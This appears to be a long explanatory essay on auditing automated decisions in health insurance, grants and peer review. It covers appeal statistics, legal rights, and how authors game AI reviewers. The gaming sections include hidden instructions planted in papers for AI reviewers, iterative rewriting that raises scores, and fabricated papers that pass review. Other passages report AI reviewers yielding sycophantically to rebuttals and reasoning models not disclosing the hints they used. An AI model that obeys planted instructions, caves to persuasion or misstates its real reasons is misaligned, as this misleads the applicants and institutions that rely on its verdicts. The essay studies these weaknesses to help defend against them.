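The first row matches a real check in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which used an LLM to settle details from clinical trial documents. Human reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 answers in which the model had least confidence, and all 24 of the others they reviewed at random. The researchers judged the method comparable to two people working independently, but 24 correct answers out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of nearly one in eight.

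Even if an audit of 300 rejections finds no errors, an insurer that refuses 100,000 claims could still have wrongly refused almost 1,000. That limit of about 1% applies only to rejections as a whole. If 15 of the 300 came from patients with rare diseases, the audit shows only that the error rate for such patients is probably below about 18%. An insurer worried about these patients would have to audit more of their rejected claims.

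When an audit does find errors, it gives an estimate of the error rate instead of only an upper limit. Six wrong rejections among 300 would suggest a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The arithmetic assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half of the wrong rejections, an audit of 300 rejections that finds no errors shows that the true rate is below about 2%, not 1%. Auditors can check many benefit claims against coverage rules or payslips. But experts disagree too much about research proposals for one second opinion to establish whether a rejection was wrong, so a funder would need several blind readers for each proposal.

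### Shadow trials, planted errors and repeat audits

In a shadow trial, which hospitals call a silent trial, an AI judges live cases while people make the decisions without seeing its verdicts. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patients, and says it has received less attention than other stages of evaluation. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says such trials vary widely in method and lack clear guidelines.

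In a shadow trial, the AI assesses cases but staff do not see its verdicts, so their decisions stay independent. Once staff can see the verdicts, they may agree with the AI because it is right or because they are following it. Suppose a funder runs a shadow trial on 1,000 applications and the AI disagrees with the human decision on 150. A panel could read all 150 without knowing who had decided what, along with a random sample of the other 850, because people and AI may have made the same mistake. The funder would learn which applicants the AI would have wrongly rejected before any of them lost a grant, but not how its reviewers would behave once they saw the AI's advice.

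An institution can test whether the people who sign catch errors by planting some, as Biswas and colleagues did in papers to test AAAI's AI reviewer. It would add old or invented cases to their normal queue, each with a wrong recommendation, and intercept the decisions before they took effect. If clinicians overruled 30 of 50 wrongly recommended refusals, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. At a 60% catch rate, if the software wrongly recommended refusal in 4% of all requests, about 1.6% of requests would still end in a wrong refusal.

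The estimate is probably optimistic, as it is when AI reviewers are tested with planted errors. Staff who know about the test may also read more carefully, though that extra care would at least continue if the institution kept planting errors.

An audit also goes out of date. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* points out that a model that passed validation may perform differently after deployment. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomized trials are too slow and inflexible for algorithms that keep changing. When a supplier updates a model, an institution can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and examine every verdict that changes.

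Comparing the overall accuracy of the old and new versions is not enough, because an update can change which applicants are wrongly rejected without changing the error rate. Suppose each version wrongly rejects 500 of 10,000 good applicants, but only 250 of them are the same people. The update would then wrongly reject 250 applicants whom the old version would have accepted. A person signing decisions one at a time couldn't see this. The institution also needs a fresh random audit after the update, because testing on old cases can't show how the new version handles new kinds of submission.

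The people who sign off need retesting even when the model stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually moved back towards their old habits. A test in the first month would have been a poor guide to how they used the tool later.

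## What happens to appeals?

Automation affects how appeals work and what they achieve. A rejected applicant starts an appeal, whereas in a random audit the institution chooses which rejections to recheck. A successful appeal corrects one decision. The institution can also learn from appeals which mistakes it keeps making, and it has to give reasons that the applicant can dispute.

AI makes it easier for insurers to refuse claims without making it easier for patients to appeal. Software can refuse thousands of claims in the time one patient needs to collect records and write an appeal letter. It may also help the insurer answer that letter faster.

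Automation could make appeals more informative. When a human panel wrongly rejects a proposal, a successful appeal reveals little about the panel's other decisions. Software applies the same rule to everybody, so one appeal can expose a fault in thousands of decisions, though the institution must act on it to correct them. The Australian government failed to do this in its Robodebt scheme. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged annual income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these unpublished rulings, but it kept using averages against other people until 2019.

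An LLM can also write a detailed explanation for every refusal, where a busy reviewer might write one line. But the explanation helps the applicant only if it gives the real reasons for the decision.

### How many denials do people appeal?

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but they do not separate denials that involved AI from the rest. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials, or 11.5%, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

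KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a lower overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This rate is not comparable to the earlier one because it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the 2025 data cannot show whether more people appealed.

Appeals differ greatly by type of care. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, examined requests for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results:

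| Place of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

People were least likely to appeal the denials that insurers were most likely to reverse. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* adds that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict tool, handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. This is a good reason to examine how naviHealth made those denials, though it does not show that nH Predict caused them.

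### Who doesn't appeal?

Most evidence on this comes from other kinds of insurance. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* surveyed 4,589 adults with private insurance in 2025. About half of those who reported a denial had challenged it. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted they had the right to make one, or did not know whom to contact. The share who appealed is much lower in insurers' records. In Affordable Care Act marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The survey's figure may be higher because people remember the denials they fought.

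*Rationing by Inconvenience* found that poorer patients and patients who underestimated their chance of winning were less likely to appeal. Among patients who did appeal, Black patients on Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and patients in worse health were less likely to win.

Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland's study of 51,299 denied claims had more mixed results. UMass Amherst reports that low-income patients won less often when they or their doctors contested a denial. But Medical Economics (2025) reports that patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups generally contested fewer denials than white patients and were more likely to succeed when they did. This may be because they appealed only their strongest cases, which would mean that many other good cases were never appealed.

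An insurer that looked for unfairness in its software by studying appeals would therefore learn least about the people who find appealing hardest.

### Why is an overturn rate not an error rate?

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 110 of them and the insurer overturns 88, an overturn rate of 80%. Even if the insurer decides every appeal correctly, nobody has checked the other 890 denials.

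- If all 890 were right, the insurer wrongly denied 88 requests, or 8.8%.
- If all 890 were wrong, it wrongly denied 88 + 890 = 978 requests, or 97.8%.

In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *w* of those appeals, then

*aw* ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ *aw* + (1 − *a*)

The answer depends almost entirely on the denials that nobody appealed:

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong |
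|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 26.6% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

Appealed denials are probably wrong more often than unappealed ones, because a doctor with strong evidence has more reason to appeal. The overturn rate is therefore unlikely to equal the error rate for all denials.

Even the range from 8.8% to 97.8% is too narrow if some appeals are decided wrongly. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has now sent a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable. It may also reverse a denial to avoid an independent review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, criticised HHS OIG for leaving out the reasons for the denials.

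A random sample avoids most of these problems. For an audit published in 2022, HHS OIG sampled 250 prior authorization denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Expert reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had said documents were missing, but HHS OIG judged the existing records sufficient.

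This allows a rough estimate of how many unappealed denials were wrong. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals, so about 6% of all denials were overturned. If all of those denials were wrong and the audited week was typical, the remaining seven percentage points came almost entirely from unappealed denials, so about 8% of unappealed denials were wrong. At the same rate, nearly 300,000 wrong denials would have gone unappealed in 2024. That is far fewer than if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones were overturned, but not far below the 380,000 denials overturned on appeal.

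Appeals reveal even less about false acceptances. A patient whose insurer approves an unnecessary operation has no reason to appeal, and an author does not appeal when a journal accepts a flawed paper. If an institution retrained its software on successful appeals alone, the software would learn to be more lenient, particularly in cases like the ones people appeal. It would get no evidence of where it was already too lenient.

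### What legal rights do people have?

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force, with changes to the GDPR under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | In force since February 2026 |
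| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output significantly affects a person, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or rights | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date uncertain |
| California's SB 1120 | A health insurer uses software to review medical necessity | A decision by a licensed clinician | In force since January 2025 |

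In the EU, Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions of this kind unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The British act now generally allows them if the institution offers the safeguards in the table, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health records.

The EU's rule may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the member states' decision to drop that change from an early draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing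 Article 22 applies in the meantime.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a plan to delay certain duties until 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, including those covered by Article 86. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the amendments to the act received final approval in June. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed duties but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether people can use the right before December 2027. The list includes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits. It does not mention peer review or research grants, and for private health insurance it covers pricing and risk assessment, not claims.

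In the US, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws similar to California's SB 1120, but the reach of these laws is limited. The Commonwealth Fund points out that states have no authority over large employers that insure their own staff. Federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 also concerns medical necessity, which insurers gave as the reason for only 5% of in-network denials in the federal marketplaces in 2024. That figure covers bills for treatment, and the share is probably higher for prior authorization.

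### When has AI decided alone?

The European and British rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took a real part. European regulators say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token gesture is not enough. Under the SCHUFA ruling, even a score meant as advice can count as the decision. The British act requires an institution to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated assessment of personal characteristics.

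By these standards, a doctor who confirms a refusal in 1.2 seconds probably has not decided it, while a clinician who reads the whole file and agrees with the software probably has. Both cases end with a signature, so an applicant cannot tell from the letter which kind of review took place. The evidence for that is in the institution's own records.

California's law bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part, and leaves the decision to a clinician. Patients don't have to prove that AI acted alone, but a regulator would still have to find out whether the clinician had really made the decision.

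### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Applicants who appeal usually respond to the reasons in the rejection letter. When an LLM makes the decision, the reasons it gives may not match the process that produced the verdict. If they don't, even a perfect response may not change the outcome.

Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding answer hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influenced them, and people also give reasons that are not their real ones.

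Software has the advantage that an institution can rerun it. Suppose a letter says the insurer refused an operation because the patient had not tried physiotherapy. The insurer can add a record of physiotherapy to the file, change nothing else and run the software again several times. If the software still refuses and now gives a different reason, the missing physiotherapy did not decide the case.

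### Who should hear the appeal?

An appeal is a weak safeguard if the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose software wrongly refuses 5% of 10,000 valid claims, all 500 patients appeal, and the second reviewer also has a 5% error rate.

| Second reviewer | Valid claims still refused after appeal |
|---|---|
| Errors independent of the software's | 25 |
| Errors correlate with the software's at 0.6 | 310 |
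| Identical verdicts to the software's | 500 |

The middle row uses the earlier formula for shared errors, 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031. Using a model from another company might not lower the correlation much. Running the same model again would reverse some refusals because its answers vary. But this would reward persistence more than merit. New evidence can help, and so can having a person read the original file before seeing the software's verdict.

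An AI reviewer can also be swayed too easily. *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments by Wang and colleagues, who gave ICLR 2025 papers to one AI reviewer and varied how confidently claims were framed. Small changes in framing shifted its scores. Wang and colleagues also list sycophancy during rebuttals, the tendency to agree with an author who objects, as a weakness of AI reviewing. They tested only one model, so other reviewers may be more or less easily swayed.

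Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied the problem more directly in *Challenging the Evaluator* and found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when it came as a user's reply than when they compared both arguments side by side. Models were also more easily persuaded by detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. An institution that uses AI to hear appeals should therefore not let applicants argue with the model that refused them. It could instead give a fresh model the original decision and the objection together, without revealing who wrote each. A person would still need to check for errors that both models share.

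### What if AI writes the appeals?

Services such as Claimable and Fight Health Insurance already use AI to draft appeals for patients. In publishing, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* lists rebuttals among the tasks that AI makes easier for authors. If AI led people to appeal 50% of Medicare Advantage denials instead of 11.5%, insurers would receive about 2 million appeals a year, up from 470,000.

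Many of those appeals would be worth making. A tool that finds the right form and writes the letter removes some of the obstacles that stop poorer patients from appealing. More successful appeals would also strengthen the financial deterrent against wrongful refusals in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where companies lose their payment for a refusal that is overturned on appeal.

The extra appeals would also make overturn rates harder to interpret. In the example of 1,000 denials, suppose AI help raises the number of appeals from 110 to 500, and 20% of the additional 390 succeed. The insurer would overturn 166 denials instead of 88, but its overturn rate would fall from 80% to 33%. It could present the lower rate as proof that its decisions had improved, although it had denied the same requests.

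An insurer that received four times as many appeals would have to hire more reviewers or give the appeals to AI as well. If it used AI, one model would write the objection and another would judge it, and a patient might go through the entire process without any person reading the file.

### Appeals in peer review and grants

Researchers have fewer rights of appeal than patients. Journals often reconsider a rejection if the author can point to a clear mistake, but conferences rarely reopen a judgment about a paper's quality. Appeals at ICLR over invented references were easier to handle because whether a cited work exists is a question of fact.

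Funders tend to limit appeals to how they ran the review. The US National Institutes of Health accepts appeals about bias, conflicts of interest, reviewers' lack of expertise and factual errors that could have changed the outcome, but not about differences of scientific opinion. The European Research Council likewise does not reopen its experts' scientific judgments. These limits are reasonable when qualified people made the judgment, because without them every disappointed applicant could demand another opinion.

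Appeals are harder to argue when an AI made the decision. An applicant could still show that an AI reviewer had invented an objection, which is a factual error. But an applicant who gets only a low score from a screening model has nothing specific to dispute. CRANE agreed to reassess its applications only after the press reported on the AI screening.

Data protection law might help some of these applicants. The GDPR and its British counterpart protect individuals, not universities, so a researcher would have to show that the decision was about them personally and that losing the grant affected them significantly enough for the law to apply.

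A funder could avoid the legal question by promising a human reading to any applicant who asks for one after AI rejects their proposal. Suppose it receives 1,000 short proposals, its software rejects 500, and a third of those applicants ask. At 20 minutes each, the readings would take about 56 hours. The funder would still need to check a random sample of the other rejections, because some applicants with good proposals would not ask.

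## How do applicants game an AI reviewer?

Gaming means changing a submission to raise its score without improving what the score should measure. Authors have always tried to please reviewers, but they can't test drafts on a human panel because they don't know who will be on it, they get one set of reviews per submission, and they face different people next time. An author who suspects that a journal uses a language model can ask a similar model for a review, revise the paper and repeat this as often as they like before submitting.

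A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail with the next, but AI models share weaknesses that make them easier to game as a group. Baumann and colleagues point out that a single way of rewriting papers can raise scores from several models at once.

Most tests of AI reviewers use papers written for human readers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, warns that such tests can overestimate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors adapt to it.

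### When does gaming pay?

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a mathematical game. Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success, because the two are strongly correlated. Parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads, and the number of books then predicts much less. The game has two players, called Jury and Contestant:

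1. Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives each submission +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Contestant has a submission *x* and may change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. Jury applies the rule to *y*, but succeeds only if the verdict is right for the original *x*.

Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) raises *f* by 2, so Contestant changes a rejected submission *x* only if some acceptable version *y* has *c*(*x*, *y*) < 2.

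Suppose a funder wants the applications that deserve more than 6 out of 10, and sets its pass mark at 6. Acceptance is worth 10 units to an applicant, less 5 for each point they add to their score without improving the work. Gaming is worthwhile for anyone who needs fewer than two extra points, so every applicant with an honest score above 4 gets in. If the funder raises the pass mark to 8, gaming is worthwhile only for applicants with honest scores above 6, so the funder again accepts the right people.

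But a good applicant with an honest score of 7 now has to spend 5 units on gaming to win a grant that honest work alone should have won. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies showing that better defences against gaming can increase the burden on applicants and make the results less fair. The results become unfair when some people can game more easily than others. If a well-resourced applicant needs 2 units to gain a point, that applicant can raise an honest score of 3.5 to 8 with 9 units. Someone who needs 10 units a point would have to spend 15 to raise an honest score of 6.5 to 8, and gives up.

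If AI reduces the cost of gaming to 1 unit per point for everyone, gaming is worthwhile for any applicant who needs fewer than ten extra points. No pass mark on a ten-point scale would then keep out bad applications.

The model suggests that Jury should rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. In a scientific paper, the wording is easier to change than the experiments.

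### Hidden instructions

Some authors hide instructions in their papers telling an AI reviewer to be favourable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 public preprints containing such instructions, often in white or microscopic type.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models resist hidden instructions. Each model reviewed 898 papers from three machine learning conferences, with and without such an instruction. The table covers papers the model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, and the ranges show how results varied between conferences.

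| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0.3–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12–59% | 12–58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |

The last column exaggerates the differences because GPT-5.4 scores more strictly. It scored 88–97% of papers below 8, compared with 13–44% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the papers Gemini scored below 8 probably needed smaller increases to reach it. The middle column is less affected by this and shows the same divide.

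Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did no better than a Gemini model released a year earlier. A conference that changes its model could lose most of its protection without noticing. The results also depended on the instruction's wording and position, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

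Teo and colleagues inserted manipulative text into 50 rejected papers and found that it strongly influenced all four review systems they tested. Their own system detected the text in eight papers, classifying most of these cases as serious ethical violations and the rest as accidents. Its scores rose by only 0.26 points on average, but the changes varied widely from paper to paper (standard deviation 1.85), so the small average doesn't mean that the text had no effect.

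### Rewriting for a higher score

Rewriting a paper to raise its AI score usually doesn't break conference rules, unlike hiding instructions in it. Baumann and colleagues use the term "paper laundering" for automatic rewriting that raises the score without improving the science. For each of 60 ICLR papers, they gave a model the source file and an AI review, and asked for one rewrite. They tested four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, at a cost of about $0.25 a paper. One prompt told the rewriting model to try to break through the reviewer's safeguards, but scores also rose with the other three.

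Many of the changes were stylistic, such as added hedging words ("may", "typically") and emphatic ones ("strong", "robust"). The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the results did not support, so a rewrite could make a paper less accurate while raising its score. Rewriting also raised the average similarity between two papers' opening sections by 6.5%, which suggests that widespread laundering would push authors towards whatever style the models score highly.

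Applicants can game an AI reviewer by changing only the abstract. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, altering about 3.5% of each paper's text. A program wrote several versions of the abstract, had an AI reviewer score the paper with each one, kept the best and repeated this, usually for five rounds. It took about five minutes and $1 a paper. The researchers tried three approaches: keeping the original meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims.

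For about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers, at least one approach produced a statistically significant rise in score. The average rise in those cases was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but these averages overstate the overall effect because they leave out the papers on which the method failed. Some of the successes may also be due to luck, since three attempts per paper, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, could produce false successes on up to 15% of papers, though 38% is well above that.

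The method did worse on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract made up only about 1.5% of the text. It succeeded on four of them (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT, and the one GPT success could easily be luck.

An author can game an AI reviewer without knowing which model the journal uses. Abstracts tuned to one model also raised scores from other models, and from the same model with different reviewing instructions. This worked on fewer papers than with the original model and instructions, but the gains were about as large when it did.

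### Revising until the reviewer is satisfied

A single rewrite makes little use of the reviewer's feedback. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise whole papers for up to eight rounds. In each round, the agent collected AI reviews, revised the paper in response to their criticisms, and kept the new version only if it got better reviews. It could freely rewrite sections that frame the work, such as the introduction and discussion, and could reword the methods and the analysis of results if the facts stayed the same. It could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs.

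Across three AI reviewers, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones:

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper, with no aim of gaming | 0.90 | 0.55 |
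| Repeated revision designed to game the reviewer | 1.53 | 1.02 |

Repeated revision with no aim of gaming the reviewer produced more than half of the full gain, so an author who keeps revising until an AI reviewer gives a favorable review could get much of the benefit unintentionally. Developers who train a model against an AI judge run a far longer version of the same process.

Changing how a paper presented its place in the field worked better than polishing its sentences. It was also easier to win praise than to remove criticism. The reviewers' view of a paper's strengths improved in 86.1% of rounds, but their criticisms became more severe in 31.6%. In 15.8% of the rounds in which the score rose, the criticism also became more severe, which an editor who looked only at the score would miss.

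In one case, an AI reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and listed as a weakness that the authors had tested their method on only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then repeated that phrase as a strength, softened its criticism and raised the score to 6.

Gaming of this kind stopped raising scores at about 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's weakness was a real gap in its experiments. It could more easily get a weak paper past a first screening than make it look outstanding. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also cites an experiment called Review Arcade, in which repeated revision did not consistently help, and says there is little evidence so far that gaming has changed real conference decisions.

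### Fabricated papers

An author can go further and invent the results. The same survey describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers without running any real experiments and AI reviewers still assessed them favourably. In another test, automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI agents, and more than half of those 10 contained fabricated or unsupported claims.

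One reason may be that AI scores depend too little on whether the evidence supports the claims. According to the survey, Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits to accepted papers that undermined this support and 540 that did not affect it. Automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. This seems to conflict with the AAAI system finding 64% of planted errors. The two tests used different models and errors, but an AI reviewer may also describe a flaw correctly and then give it little weight in the score.

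Like AI reviewers, human reviewers rarely check whether an experiment took place. The effort needed to write a convincing fake has given them some protection, but AI removes much of that effort.

### Doesn't clearer writing deserve a higher score?

Reviewers are supposed to consider presentation, and a paper that explains its contribution well is more useful to readers, so an AI reviewer may be right to give it a higher score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites APRES, a system that improves a paper's presentation without changing its core content. Experts often preferred the revised versions. Such help is particularly valuable to researchers who don't write easily in English.

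Some evidence suggests that clarity does not explain all of the gains. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, though a clear abstract might also help a reviewer recognise that a paper is sound. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the old ones, but the study measured fluency by how well an old language model could predict the text, which is weak evidence of whether a scientist would understand it better.

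AI reviewers also criticize unclear writing less than people do. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that the share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for human reviewers. Such a model seems unlikely to raise a score by a whole point because the writing is clear, though clear writing may affect its scores without being mentioned in its reviews.

Keeping the evidence fixed, as Yang and colleagues did, rules out better science as the explanation but not better communication. An experiment could separate communication from gaming as follows:

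1. Choose a set of papers and fix their data, figures, equations and proofs.
2. Have a skilled editor revise each paper for clarity without seeing any AI reviews.
3. Have a program revise the original paper against an AI reviewer's feedback.
4. Give all three versions of each paper to separate groups of experts, who don't know that other versions exist, and to AI models that took no part in the revision.
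5. Ask everyone for a score, and ask the experts factual questions about what the paper did and what its limitations are.

If the program had made the papers clearer, experts would answer more questions about them correctly and score them higher. If only the AI scores rose, or if experts became worse at identifying the papers' limitations, the program would have gamed the AI reviewer.

Because human scores are noisy, the experiment would need many reviews. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS scores, the variance between reviewers of the same paper is 0.24 + 1.27 = 1.51. With three experts for each version, the difference between two versions' average scores has a variance of 2 × 1.51/3, or about 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.3 points, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

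(2.8/0.3)² × 1 ≈ 88 papers

Having three experts review each of three versions of 88 papers takes 792 reviews. That is about 1% of the reviews ICLR collected in 2026, so a large conference could collect that many.

### What can institutions do?

**Cleaning the input** can remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, by using software to compare the text extracted from a file with what appears on the page. Teo and colleagues credit their system's eight detections partly to giving it images of the pages as well as the text. Some hidden text is innocent, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person should check before accusing anyone. Asking a model to look for suspicious instructions catches many of them, but *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that this works less well once attackers adapt. Cleaning doesn't help against a rewritten abstract, because all of its text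 is visible.

**Conferences can treat gaming as misconduct.** ICLR classifies hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, and ICML rejects papers that contain them. Conferences can enforce these rules because the hidden text is evidence. Rewriting a paper to appeal to an AI reviewer leaves no such evidence, and a conference can hardly ban authors from presenting their work in a favourable light. It could ban them from using AI reviews to revise their papers, but it couldn't tell who had done so, and the ban would deprive honest authors of useful feedback.

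**Institutions could keep the model secret or change it.** Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. The abstracts that worked on several models support this, although their lower success rate shows that secrecy helps a little. But Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can audit them, and rejected applicants need to know how the institution judged them. A conference could choose its models at random after the deadline and publish the details after making its decisions. If it used different models for different papers, though, some authors would get a more lenient one. Having every chosen model review every paper would avoid this but cost more.

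AI detectors try to tell whether AI helped write a paper, which is the wrong question if authors may use it for editing. Their results also depend on how they read the document. In an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a detector gave 28.2% the maximum AI score when it assessed each document as a whole. When it assessed 100 words at a time, the share with high-confidence results fell to 12.7%. That setting alone would have determined whether about 150 papers came under suspicion. False accusations are a particular concern for non-native English speakers, and people who want to hide their use of AI can often fool a detector by paraphrasing.

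**Reviewers can ask for evidence that is hard to fake.** *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a controlled study in which access to code, logs and records of program runs raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. This fits the logic of strategic classification, since faking a consistent set of these records takes more work than rewriting a paragraph. Requiring them also makes more work for honest authors, and it is less useful in fields whose results don't come from a computer. AI agents may also make the records easier to fake.

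An institution can also reduce the reward for gaming by not using AI scores, as AAAI did. An author could still try to influence the AI's comments, but a human reader could compare them with the paper. A conference that wants to use AI scores should first have people try to game the system and measure how far the scores move, as Baumann and colleagues recommend.

### Gaming grant and claims decisions

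These experiments all used scientific papers, so the risk for grants and insurance claims has to be judged mainly from how those systems work.

Grant applicants have an unusual advantage because they can download the same models that some funders use. Funders that want to keep proposals confidential tend to run open-weight models on their own computers, so applicants could test drafts on the same model as often as they liked without the funder knowing. Even a small gain in score could move an application far up the ranking. When Thelwall and colleagues had Gemma score applications to one British call, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.25 points. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a rewrite that added 0.25 points would move an application from the middle of the ranking to about the top 16%. The summary would be the obvious part to rewrite, since reading the full text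 did not clearly help the models that scored the Swedish fellowship applications.

The consequences of gaming depend on what happens after the AI's screening. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, an applicant who fools the software only gets a full review, which may still end in rejection. In a process like CRANE's, where nobody read the proposals that the AI rejected, applicants who gamed the software might have taken places in the human review from those who did not.

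Insurance claims are harder to game by rewording alone, because approval depends on facts such as a diagnosis or an earlier treatment. Inventing those facts is fraud, which is much riskier than rewriting an abstract. But doctors often have some freedom in describing pain or disability, and software could help them find the description most likely to win approval.

Medicare's WISeR pilot lets a doctor resubmit a refused request any number of times, so doctors can learn from the real system's responses and not just from a copy. Many will be supplying documents that were missing, which is what CMS wants, but the approval rate would also rise if they were learning which phrases the software accepts. To tell the difference, CMS could compare a random sample of approved requests with the patients' full medical records. It has particular reason to check the requests that software approved on its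 own.

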